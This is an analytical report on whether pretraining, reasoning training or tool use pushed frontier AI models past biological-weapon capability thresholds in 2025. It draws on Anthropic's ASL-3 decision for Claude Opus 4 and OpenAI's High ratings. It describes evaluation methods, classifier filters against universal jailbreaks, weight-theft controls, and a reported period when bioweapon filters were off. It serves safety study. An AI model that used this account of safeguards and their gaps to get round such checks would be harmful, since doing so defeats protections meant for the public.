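# Which development stage produced the threshold-crossing capabilities of frontier AI models in 2024 and 2025

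## How frontier models are built and how capability thresholds work

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They are large neural networks that write text and code, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic (the Claude models) and OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT). Both companies have published policies that specify in advance which dangerous abilities call for stronger protections. In 2025 both first released models under those protections, Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent, because neither could rule out that its new system would help a novice make a biological weapon.

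Abilities of this kind build up over several stages of development. A developer trains a model on a vast body of text, trains it further on problems with checkable answers, and connects it to tools such as a web browser. It matters which stage produced the abilities that worried the two companies, because some stages are easier to monitor than others. Training on text takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so outsiders may be able to notice it and governments may be able to control it. Connecting a finished model to a browser takes only a programmer and some ordinary software. Watching giant training runs would catch most of the danger if most of it came from those runs, but if a good share came from tools, a model could become dangerous months after its training had ended.

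### From raw text to a working agent

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, development starts with data. Developers collect text and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful content. They then pretrain the model, which is a network of simple units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights, are numbers that training can adjust. The training software shows the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of examples gives the model a broad store of facts and a general grasp of how they relate. Researchers measure progress by the pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

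Pretraining produces a base model. The model may have learned a great deal of virology from textbooks and papers, but it does little reliably except continue text. When asked a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions in the same style.

In reasoning reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or coding tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. After enough rounds, the model habitually writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, tries alternatives and corrects itself before giving a final answer. Because the reward indicates only whether an answer was right, this stage may add few new facts and mostly make existing ones usable. This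 is a guess, and much of the dispute over which stage produced the threshold-crossing capabilities depends on whether it is correct.

Developers also do other kinds of later training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on chosen examples from one field or in one format. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward answers that people prefer, which makes the model polite and cooperative, and they train it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training can hide an ability without removing it, which matters for safety testing. In distillation, a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward, since it needs a teacher that is already ahead, but it lets a model acquire reasoning habits without its own large reinforcement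 learning run.

Compute used while answering does not change the model's weights. A developer or user lets the model write a longer chain of steps, or make several attempts and pick one. Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 can switch between a quick standard mode and an "extended thinking" mode. Comparing the two modes of one model isolates the effect of the extra compute, but not that of the reinforcement learning, which stays in the weights when extended thinking is off and may improve the short answers too. The comparison will therefore tend to understate what reasoning training contributed.

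Developers add tools and a scaffold to the trained model. The scaffold is software that prompts the model, runs the web searches or code it requests, and returns the results, repeating this until the task is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other applications. A model with a search tool no longer has to remember a fact, and a model that can run code can check its own arithmetic. Neither tool changes the model's weights. This stage still overlaps with training, because developers can also reward a model for finishing tasks with tools, and a model without that practice may use the same tools poorly.

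Most general accounts of 2025 credit the later stages of development. The October 2025 interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) attributed the year's gains mainly to reinforcement learning and to compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come from larger models. But it also reported that the four largest training runs to date had all produced models in 2025. Pretraining and reinforcement learning were growing in the same months, often within the same product, and companies disclose little about how much of each went into a given model. The attribution also rests largely on tests of mathematics, coding and general science, where answers are easiest to check and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so it may not hold for biology.

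### Lines that developers draw in advance

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) governed the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, and version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. The policy centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which existing protections would leave meaningfully more risk and Anthropic must strengthen them. The protections are grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for every earlier Claude model. ASL-3 adds stronger protections against misuse of the model and against theft of its weights by criminals and other non-state attackers.

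Anthropic requires ASL-3 for models that reach its CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or deploy such weapons. The policy's appendix compares a would-be attacker who has full access to the model with the same person using the online resources of 2023. In both cases the attacker has money, up to a year and no specialised expertise at the start. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to state programmes that already employ experts.

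Anthropic set two thresholds for autonomous AI research. AI R&D-4 is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and AI R&D-5 is the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress. Both would be hard to test directly, so Anthropic chose an easier checkpoint below them, which is a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours. A model that cannot do those tasks on its own is safely below both thresholds.

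The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two capability levels. High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, beyond what that person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. High systems need safeguards before release, and Critical systems also need them during development.

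The two biological definitions are similar. Anthropic measures improvement from 2023 and OpenAI from 2021, rather than from the previous model, so a model can cross the threshold through several generations of improvement, to which every stage of development contributed. The last upgrade before a decision may account for only a small part of the total gain.

### How a developer tests for a threshold

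Developers rely on proxy tests because nobody can directly test whether novices would build weapons with a model's help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 sorts these proxies into two types. A rule-out test is one that any dangerous model should pass, so a model that fails is judged to be below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder, and consistent success on it is evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are also slow and expensive because they usually require trials with human participants, and most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

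Anthropic combined the two types in a set of long virology tasks. It decided before testing that a score below 50% would rule the model out, a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in, and anything between would call for more evidence. Another common test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of hard laboratory troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, with expert human scores for comparison. To measure overall ability rather than danger, researchers can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single scale.

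Testers want to measure a model's full capabilities. A model with refusal training might decline a question that it could answer, and an attacker might find a way around the refusal. Anthropic therefore tests helpful-only versions, which lack the training to refuse. For Claude Opus 4, it tested several snapshots from different points in training, in both standard and extended thinking modes where possible, and compiled all the scores into the report that went to its decision-makers. OpenAI similarly tests a version with almost no safety refusals, using the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later build a better scaffold. However, on one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the final models, which had safety training, scored higher than the helpful-only versions.

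Testing a model with every advantage at once makes sense for safety because it shows how far an attacker might get. But such a test cannot show how much the base model, reasoning and the search tool each contributed to the score, so it is hard to trace a capability to one stage of development.

Rule-out tests are also why a company may apply safeguards without concluding that a model crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, it must act as though the model had passed it. According to a footnote in the policy, the company expects a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still cannot exclude the risk to its own satisfaction. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on this basis, as a provisional measure. At OpenAI, automated tests have "indicative thresholds". If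 a model exceeds them, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and may ask for deeper study. Work on safeguards starts as soon as a model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, before any formal finding.

This situation has persisted. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy that February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were out by the time it ended. Anthropic (2026) also determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Later in 2026, OpenAI similarly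 concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity.

"Threshold-crossing" is a loose label for what happened in 2025. In biology, the change to explain is that developers could no longer rule out that their models had reached the capability threshold. A fairly modest rise in scores can cause this if the earlier scores were already near the rule-out mark.

### What counts as enough progress to test again

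Full assessments take substantial resources, so Anthropic required one when a new model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed. Either of two conditions was enough. The first was a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains. This means that a pretrained model does as well as the earlier one would have done with four times the training compute, whether the gain came from more chips or better algorithms. The second was the accumulation of six months of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out capability, such as better prompting and scaffolds.

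Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1, an incremental update released that August, met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4. The policy therefore required no new assessment, but Anthropic ran some automated tests anyway.

Anthropic's policy thus assumes that danger can grow both during pretraining and afterwards. It has a unit for measuring progress in pretraining but tracks the later stages by elapsed time, because the company did not yet have a metric that could estimate the effect of later improvements more precisely. The two conditions are met at about the same time. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to May 2024 training compute at the frontier grew 4.2-fold a year and better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold. Together that is nearly twelvefold a year, and at that rate a fourfold rise takes a little under seven months.

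The same estimate includes a third factor, 3-fold a year for improvements after pretraining, which Anthropic labelled informal. Multiplied together, the three factors give about 35-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors become sums, compute accounts for about 40% of that growth, algorithms for 29% and later improvements for 31%. The estimate covers a period before the first reasoning models, and its figure for later improvements is a guess. It also assumes that the factors multiply, so that a given improvement has the same effect whatever else has changed, which may not be true of scores on dangerous-capability tests.

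### Why credit depends on order

In an invented example, an old model scores 20 on a test, and the developer has set the threshold at 60. Larger pretraining alone raises the score to 30, and reasoning reinforcement learning alone raises it to 35. Doing both raises it to 55, and adding tools to that model raises it to 62.

The number of points credited to reinforcement learning depends on whether it came before or after larger pretraining, even though the final model is the same. If reinforcement learning came first, it raised the score from 20 to 35, a gain of 15 points. If larger pretraining came first, reinforcement learning raised the score from 30 to 55, a gain of 25 points.

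| Order of changes | Larger pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Tools | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning, tools | 10 | 25 | 7 | 62 |
| Reinforcement learning, pretraining, tools | 20 | 15 | 7 | 62 |

Pretraining alone adds 10 points and reinforcement learning alone adds 15, but together they add 35. The extra 10 points come from the combination, plausibly because a larger base model knows more and reinforcement learning teaches it to use that knowledge better. One way to divide the credit is to average each stage's contribution over the possible orders, a method game theorists use to split a coalition's winnings among its members. This gives pretraining 15 points and reinforcement learning 20. The convention is reasonable, but no experiment produced either figure. Extending it fairly to tools would require eight scores, one for every combination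 of the three changes, and the example has only five. For real frontier models, the public usually has even fewer.

The stage that crosses a threshold depends on where the developer sets it. Tools added the least, 7 of the 42 points gained, but took the score over the threshold. If the developer had set the threshold at 50, whichever kind of training came second would have crossed it instead.

"Which stage produced the capability?" is therefore really three questions, and they can have three different answers.

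Finding which stage added most requires comparisons that change one thing and keep the rest fixed, and the answer will usually be a range. In the example, reinforcement learning adds 15 to 25 points and pretraining adds 10 to 20, depending on which comes first. Reinforcement learning adds more when the two are compared at the same position in the order. But when it comes first, it adds 15 points and pretraining then adds 20. An observer who watched a company add reasoning to an old base model and later enlarge the base would therefore credit the larger base with more.

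A stage was indispensable if the score would not have reached 60 without it. Without tools, the score is 55. Without reinforcement learning, the score before tools is 30, so tools would have to add 30 points. Without larger pretraining, they would have to add 25. Tools might add more than 7 points to a weaker model, since a search engine can stand in for missing knowledge, but probably not that many. All three stages were therefore most likely indispensable, but this does not show which mattered more.

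Release dates often show which development stage came last. Knowing this explains least about where an ability came from, but it matters most for deciding when to test. OpenAI's framework covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, as well as existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for instance through a major new feature. Under that rule, OpenAI may have to reassess a model even if its weights have not changed.

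## Anthropic's ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day. Opus 4, the more capable model, became the first Claude model under ASL-3 protections, while Sonnet 4 stayed at the ASL-2 baseline. Anthropic had run nearly all the same biological tests on both. The two models belong to one generation and apparently differ in size, so their scores are some of the best public evidence on whether the worrying abilities came from greater model size or from something the two models share.

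Anthropic concluded only that it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It wrote in the system card that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 has definitively passed the capabilities threshold". It ruled this out for Sonnet 4, and it ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, for both models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was blunter in an interview with TIME that the newsletter Obsolete quoted. He said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

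### Protections built before the tests

Anthropic started building the protections before it had a model that might need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous model, was "sufficiently far below" the CBRN-3 threshold for release under ASL-2. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved somewhat on biological proxy tasks, and Anthropic expected models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice refining them.

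The main protection against misuse is a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate language models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get past a model's refusals on many questions. The experts it consulted thought an attacker would need help over a long period and many conversations, so a trick that extracts a single fact mattered much less. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic tested the filters on Sonnet 3.7 by paying outside hackers to try to get past them.

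In its announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for protecting the weights from theft. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed and might be noticed. Anthropic also kept the option of removing or adjusting the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

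This preparation makes the activation weaker evidence about Opus 4's abilities. A company can activate protections it already has working over a modest doubt, but it might want much stronger evidence if building them would delay a release for months. Anthropic's policy also lets it apply a higher standard without being sure a model needs it. The test scores are therefore a better guide than the decision to how much Opus 4 had improved.

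### The planning trial

Anthropic's most direct test used human participants. Groups of 8 to 10 people, recruited through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and could use its extended thinking and Research tools. All participants could use any software, but Anthropic did not advise them on which tools would help. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Few developers had published anything similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and has an entry only for Anthropic.

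The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, compared with 42% ± 11% for people using Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for people using Opus 4. The uplift, which is each group's average score divided by the control group's, was 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Anthropic had run the trial for Sonnet 3.7 in its previous round of testing, and that model's uplift was 1.53× under Deloitte's updated rubric.

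Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8× or less in the trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, but Anthropic considered this too close to rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold.

The arithmetic supports that caution. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of exactly 2.8×. One of the nine control participants scoring about 23 points lower would have been enough to lower the average that much. The uplift ratio is especially sensitive to the control group's average, which was low and came from a small group with widely spread scores.

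The size of the uncertainty depends on what "±" means, which Anthropic did not specify. It might be the standard deviation, which describes how far individual participants' scores were from their group's average. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so for a group of nine it is a third of the standard deviation. For the control group this is 13 ÷ 3, or about 4.3 points, which is 17% of its score. For the Opus 4 group it is 7% of the score. The square root of the sum of their squares gives an error of about 19% on the ratio, and a 95% interval extends roughly two such errors either way. The table gives this rough calculation for the three likely meanings of "±".

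| Meaning of "±" | 95% interval, Sonnet 4 uplift | 95% interval, Opus 4 uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores, nine people per group | 1.2× to 2.5× | 1.8× to 3.6× |
| 95% interval around the group average | 0.9× to 3.0× | 1.4× to 4.4× |
| Standard error of the group average | 0.5× to 5.3× | 0.8× to 7.6× |

Opus 4's interval includes 2.8× in every row, so the trial was too small to show whether the model was above or below that threshold. Sonnet 4's interval is entirely below 2.8× only in the first row. Anthropic must therefore have based its confidence about Sonnet 4 partly on its other tests.

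Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that the upper line, five times the control score of 25%, would be 125%. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. If scores stop at 100%, the highest possible uplift in this trial was 4×, and no model could have reached the upper line. Anthropic also had an alternative upper line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would have required a score of 105%. If both assumptions are right, the trial could have cleared a model or been inconclusive, but could not have shown that a model was dangerous. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the available tests made the risk plausible and none of them excluded it.

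Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. Anthropic reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these errors than the control group. Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying one out. Anthropic acknowledged that a written exercise doesn't test hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence, and a small laboratory pilot in 2024 had found no uplift.

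### Virology tasks, knowledge questions and expert judgement

Anthropic also tested the models without human participants. It developed two long-form virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and the research company Signature Science. In these tasks, a model worked as an agent with tools and had to complete every part of a multi-step process correctly, including design work and laboratory protocols. The rule-out mark was 0.50 and the rule-in mark was 0.80.

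Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task and 0.720 on the second, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Opus 4 therefore passed the rule-in mark on one of the two tasks. Both of Sonnet 4's scores fell between the rule-out and rule-in marks, so Anthropic had not ruled it out on these tasks either. Anthropic said it was less concerned about Sonnet 4 because the model remained below the rule-in mark, which is a weaker standard than scoring below the rule-out mark.

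Both scores come from five attempts per virology task, which probably overstates what an unskilled user would get, because they could not tell which attempt was correct. Anthropic made the same argument about a set of SecureBio questions on creative but harmless biological engineering. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on these questions and Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37, but with the best of 30 attempts at each question, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.74. Anthropic preferred the averages because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was correct.

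Scores on the knowledge tests hardly changed between generations. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons and collected answers from novices, people with relevant degrees, and experts with doctorates. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each did better than the experts on 17 questions, compared with 18 each for Sonnet 3.7 and an earlier Claude model. The threshold was 27. Anthropic considered the results unreliable because human graders marked the answers.

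On VCT, SecureBio's troubleshooting test, Anthropic used the hardest format, in which a model must select every correct answer and no wrong ones. Expert virologists average 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 all scored above that, so the test could no longer rule anything out. Sonnet 4 scored lower than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's system card puts Opus 4 slightly ahead of Sonnet 3.7, but a table in its February 2026 risk report puts Opus 4 slightly behind.

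| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× | 2.8× and 5× |
| Virology task 1 | lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.50 and 0.80 |
| Virology task 2 | lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 | 0.50 and 0.80 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Creative biology, average score | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 | none |
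| VCT | 39.7% | lower than Sonnet 3.7 | close to Sonnet 3.7 | 22.1% (experts) |

Anthropic also tested the models on four parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on laboratory biology, without giving them search or specialist software. Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but was far below it on reading figures. Sonnet 4 improved on the same three subjects and approached the baseline. Some of the progress between generations therefore came from the models themselves rather than from tools.

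Anthropic gave expert judgement more weight than one might expect from the quantitative results alone. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days in long conversations with the models, trying to get help with weapons development. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. They found some improvement in Sonnet 4, but too little to increase the harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers said that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

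The gains that worried Anthropic were in helping a novice through known steps, and they did not extend to the more advanced abilities covered by the CBRN-4 threshold. All three models scored clearly below the rule-out mark on four of six computational biology tasks, and leaked answers had inflated some of the other scores. A bioengineering expert who spent two days with Opus 4 found it about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7.

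### Knowledge scores and multi-step tasks

The results are consistent with the new ability coming from later training. Scores on the knowledge questions and VCT barely moved, though they should have risen if Opus 4 had improved mainly by memorising more virology. Scores did rise on tasks that involved combining facts, keeping a long job on track and using tools, which are skills that reasoning reinforcement learning and practice with tools should improve. The knowledge tests also had room for higher scores, since Anthropic reported in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, reached 48.3% on VCT.

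This argument is weaker than it looks, because small improvements multiply over a long task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 35% of the time. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. A knowledge test with questions about single steps would show a gain of only five percentage points, or fewer than two questions out of 33, which nobody could distinguish from noise in the grading.

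A slightly better grasp of biology, which a larger pretraining run might provide, could therefore explain both the flat knowledge scores and the rising task scores. In its summary, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had better biology knowledge in specific areas and better tool use, with mixed results on dangerous knowledge. This pattern is some evidence that the model had not memorised many new facts, but it does not show whether the gains came from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

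### The larger and smaller siblings

Comparing Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 favours scale as the explanation for the jump in capabilities. Anthropic does not publish the size of either model, but it sells Opus as its most capable line and Sonnet as a cheaper one, and outsiders generally assume that Opus is larger. Anthropic describes the two models' training data in the same terms, including public web text up to March 2025, and lists the same later training methods for both. Both can also use extended thinking. If new training methods alone had produced the jump, Sonnet 4 should have shown most of it.

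In the planning trial, uplift rose by 1.00 from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. Of that increase, 0.17 came between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and 0.83 came between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Opus 4 scored 0.28 higher than Sonnet 4 on the first virology task and 0.085 higher on the second.

Comparing the Opus 4 group with the Sonnet 4 group is also more reliable than comparing either group's uplift with a fixed line, because the result doesn't depend on the control group's score. The Opus 4 group scored 21 points higher. If "±" is the standard deviation, this gap is 3.7 times its standard error, which is strong evidence of a real difference. If "±" is a 95% interval, the ratio is 2.4, which is still fairly convincing. The gap could easily be chance only if "±" is a standard error, which makes the ratio 1.2.

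So Opus 4 was probably better than Sonnet 4 at helping novices plan. Whether its size was the reason is much less certain.

The group using Sonnet 4 had an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final version. The trial therefore probably overstates the gap between the released models, by an unknown amount. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision. The virology tasks do not have this flaw, since for the second task Anthropic reported the best result from several snapshots of each model.

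Training differences are a bigger problem. Anthropic did not disclose how much pretraining or reinforcement learning either model received. Because Opus 4 was the flagship model, Anthropic might have given it more reinforcement learning or different practice tasks, in which case the sibling gap would include some of the effect of later training. The opposite error is also possible, because if Anthropic trained Sonnet 4 partly on a larger model's outputs, some of Sonnet 4's gain would be due to that model's larger pretraining run.

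The participants' use of extended thinking and Research also affected the result, but Anthropic did not report how often each group used them. A stronger model may gain more from a search tool because it writes better queries and recognises poor sources. The 21-point gap is therefore the difference between two combinations of model, tools and user.

Even a perfect comparison would measure only what size adds to a model already trained with 2025 methods. As in the invented example earlier, larger pretraining may add much less without reasoning reinforcement learning. Anthropic never released the fourth model needed to separate the effects of size and training methods, one as large as Opus 4 but trained with Sonnet 3.7's methods.

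Later models are the strongest evidence that scale is not the whole explanation. By February 2026 Anthropic had tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the first virology task. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and fastest line and is marketed as its least capable, but Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, three quarters of the way from Sonnet 4's score to Opus 4's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, higher than both Opus 4 and the later Opus 4.6.

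A smaller model could thus reach nearly the same score within months. Anthropic has not published what changed, but better pretraining data, more reinforcement learning or training on a larger model's outputs could each have contributed. A bigger model probably let Anthropic reach this level in May 2025 rather than somewhat later, but it was not the only way to get there.

### Commitments that changed before the release

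Some critics objected to how Anthropic had revised its rules. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, argued on the day of the release that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the next set of warning signs would be ready before it released a model at the current level. Anthropic had not published the ASL-4 warning signs when Opus 4 came out.

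Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that, since an October 2024 revision, the levels had referred to sets of safeguards rather than kinds of model. The company also said that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but noted that the original promise had also covered specific warning-sign tests, which were still missing. The policy's main version history did not highlight the change, which readers could find only in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

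The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates the change to 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release. Anthropic reasoned that thresholds do not fall naturally into numbered levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

A second revision took effect on 14 May, about a week before the release. As Anthropic explained at the time, it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal the weights. Previously the policy had excluded only insiders working under the control of a foreign state. After a reader of his article raised this change, Lovely called it the more significant retreat. Anthropic argued that the danger from CBRN-3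 models comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

Anthropic's reply is stronger on procedure than on substance. The company followed its own process, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. But the company also writes the rules, runs the tests and decides whether it has complied. Another reader noted that, because Anthropic never determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, it is unclear whether the company had "reached ASL-3" in the sense of the 2023 promise.

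Neither revision moved the CBRN-3 threshold, so the biological results mean the same under the old and new rules.

### What happened to the threshold after Opus 4

Anthropic has not published a finding that Opus 4 was above or below the threshold. In September 2025 it still described the decision as precautionary. In the February 2026 risk report, it wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4" and its more advanced models. It attributed this uncertainty to not knowing how skilled an attacker would be, disagreement among experts about how much hands-on skill matters, and its use of tests that were stand-ins for the real tasks.

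Since launching Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for any model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it assesses by comparing scores on automated tests. By February 2026 this requirement covered Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 remained under ASL-2. Anthropic now reserves the expensive planning trial for models behind the frontier, for which it needs to decide whether ASL-2 is enough.

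Anthropic therefore did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. Its risk report instead listed Opus 4's result from the previous May, 2.53×, beside a 2.8× line now labelled the "ASL-3 threshold". The model that set the standard for ASL-3 had thus scored below the published threshold in the company's own human trial. Applying ASL-3 anyway makes sense as a precaution, but it limits what anyone can infer from later ASL-3 releases. They show that a model was generally about as capable as Opus 4, but they are not separate evidence that it would help someone make a weapon.

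Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and by version 3.4, in July, it had replaced the CBRN-3 threshold with one for "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". The new threshold still centers on significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, but it no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that cross it. The company no longer defines future safety levels through fixed lists of controls, and it uses the ASL labels only for protections it already has.

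The practical question is now whether models have reached a higher threshold, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of weapons. According to a news report that Webull carried in August 2026, Anthropic did not go as far as saying that its models could do this. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes Anthropic's tests of this ability in one of its 2026 models. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace these experts, largely because it showed poor strategic judgement and was worse than they were at generating ideas.

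Anthropic has also become less confident about the remaining risk. In February 2026 it rated the contribution of its models to catastrophic chemical and biological risk as "very low but not negligible". By August the rating was "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had also revised the February rating to "low". He criticised Anthropic for keeping its weights under ASL-3 security although its models had become far more capable, since ASL-3 does not aim to stop nation states.

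The protections also had a serious gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

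## OpenAI's High designations in biology

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI made its own precautionary decision and designated ChatGPT agent High in biology. The agent gave a model from an existing family a web browser, a command line and access to a user's files. OpenAI described it as one more small step by models that had been close to the High level for months, although the tools appear to have carried the model over the threshold.

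### The ratings before July 2025

The first version of the Preparedness Framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In biology, Medium meant that a model gave experts meaningfully better help, while High, as in the later version, concerned help to novices. OpenAI would release only models that it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place.

| Date | Model or product | OpenAI's biological rating |
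|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Medium |
| December 2024 | o1 | Medium |
| February 2025 | Deep research | Medium, near High |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Medium |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High |
| 7 August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Treated as High |

GPT-4o was a conventional chat model. The o1 models were OpenAI's first with reasoning reinforcement learning. In their system cards, OpenAI judged that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It did not think they could help non-experts do so, because the models could not replace hands-on laboratory skill.

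The move from Low to Medium therefore coincided with the introduction of reasoning training. But in February 2025 OpenAI also rated GPT-4.5 Medium, a model it built by scaling up pretraining and released without reasoning training. So a model could reach Medium by either route, and the four-level scale is too coarse to show which route had raised capabilities more.

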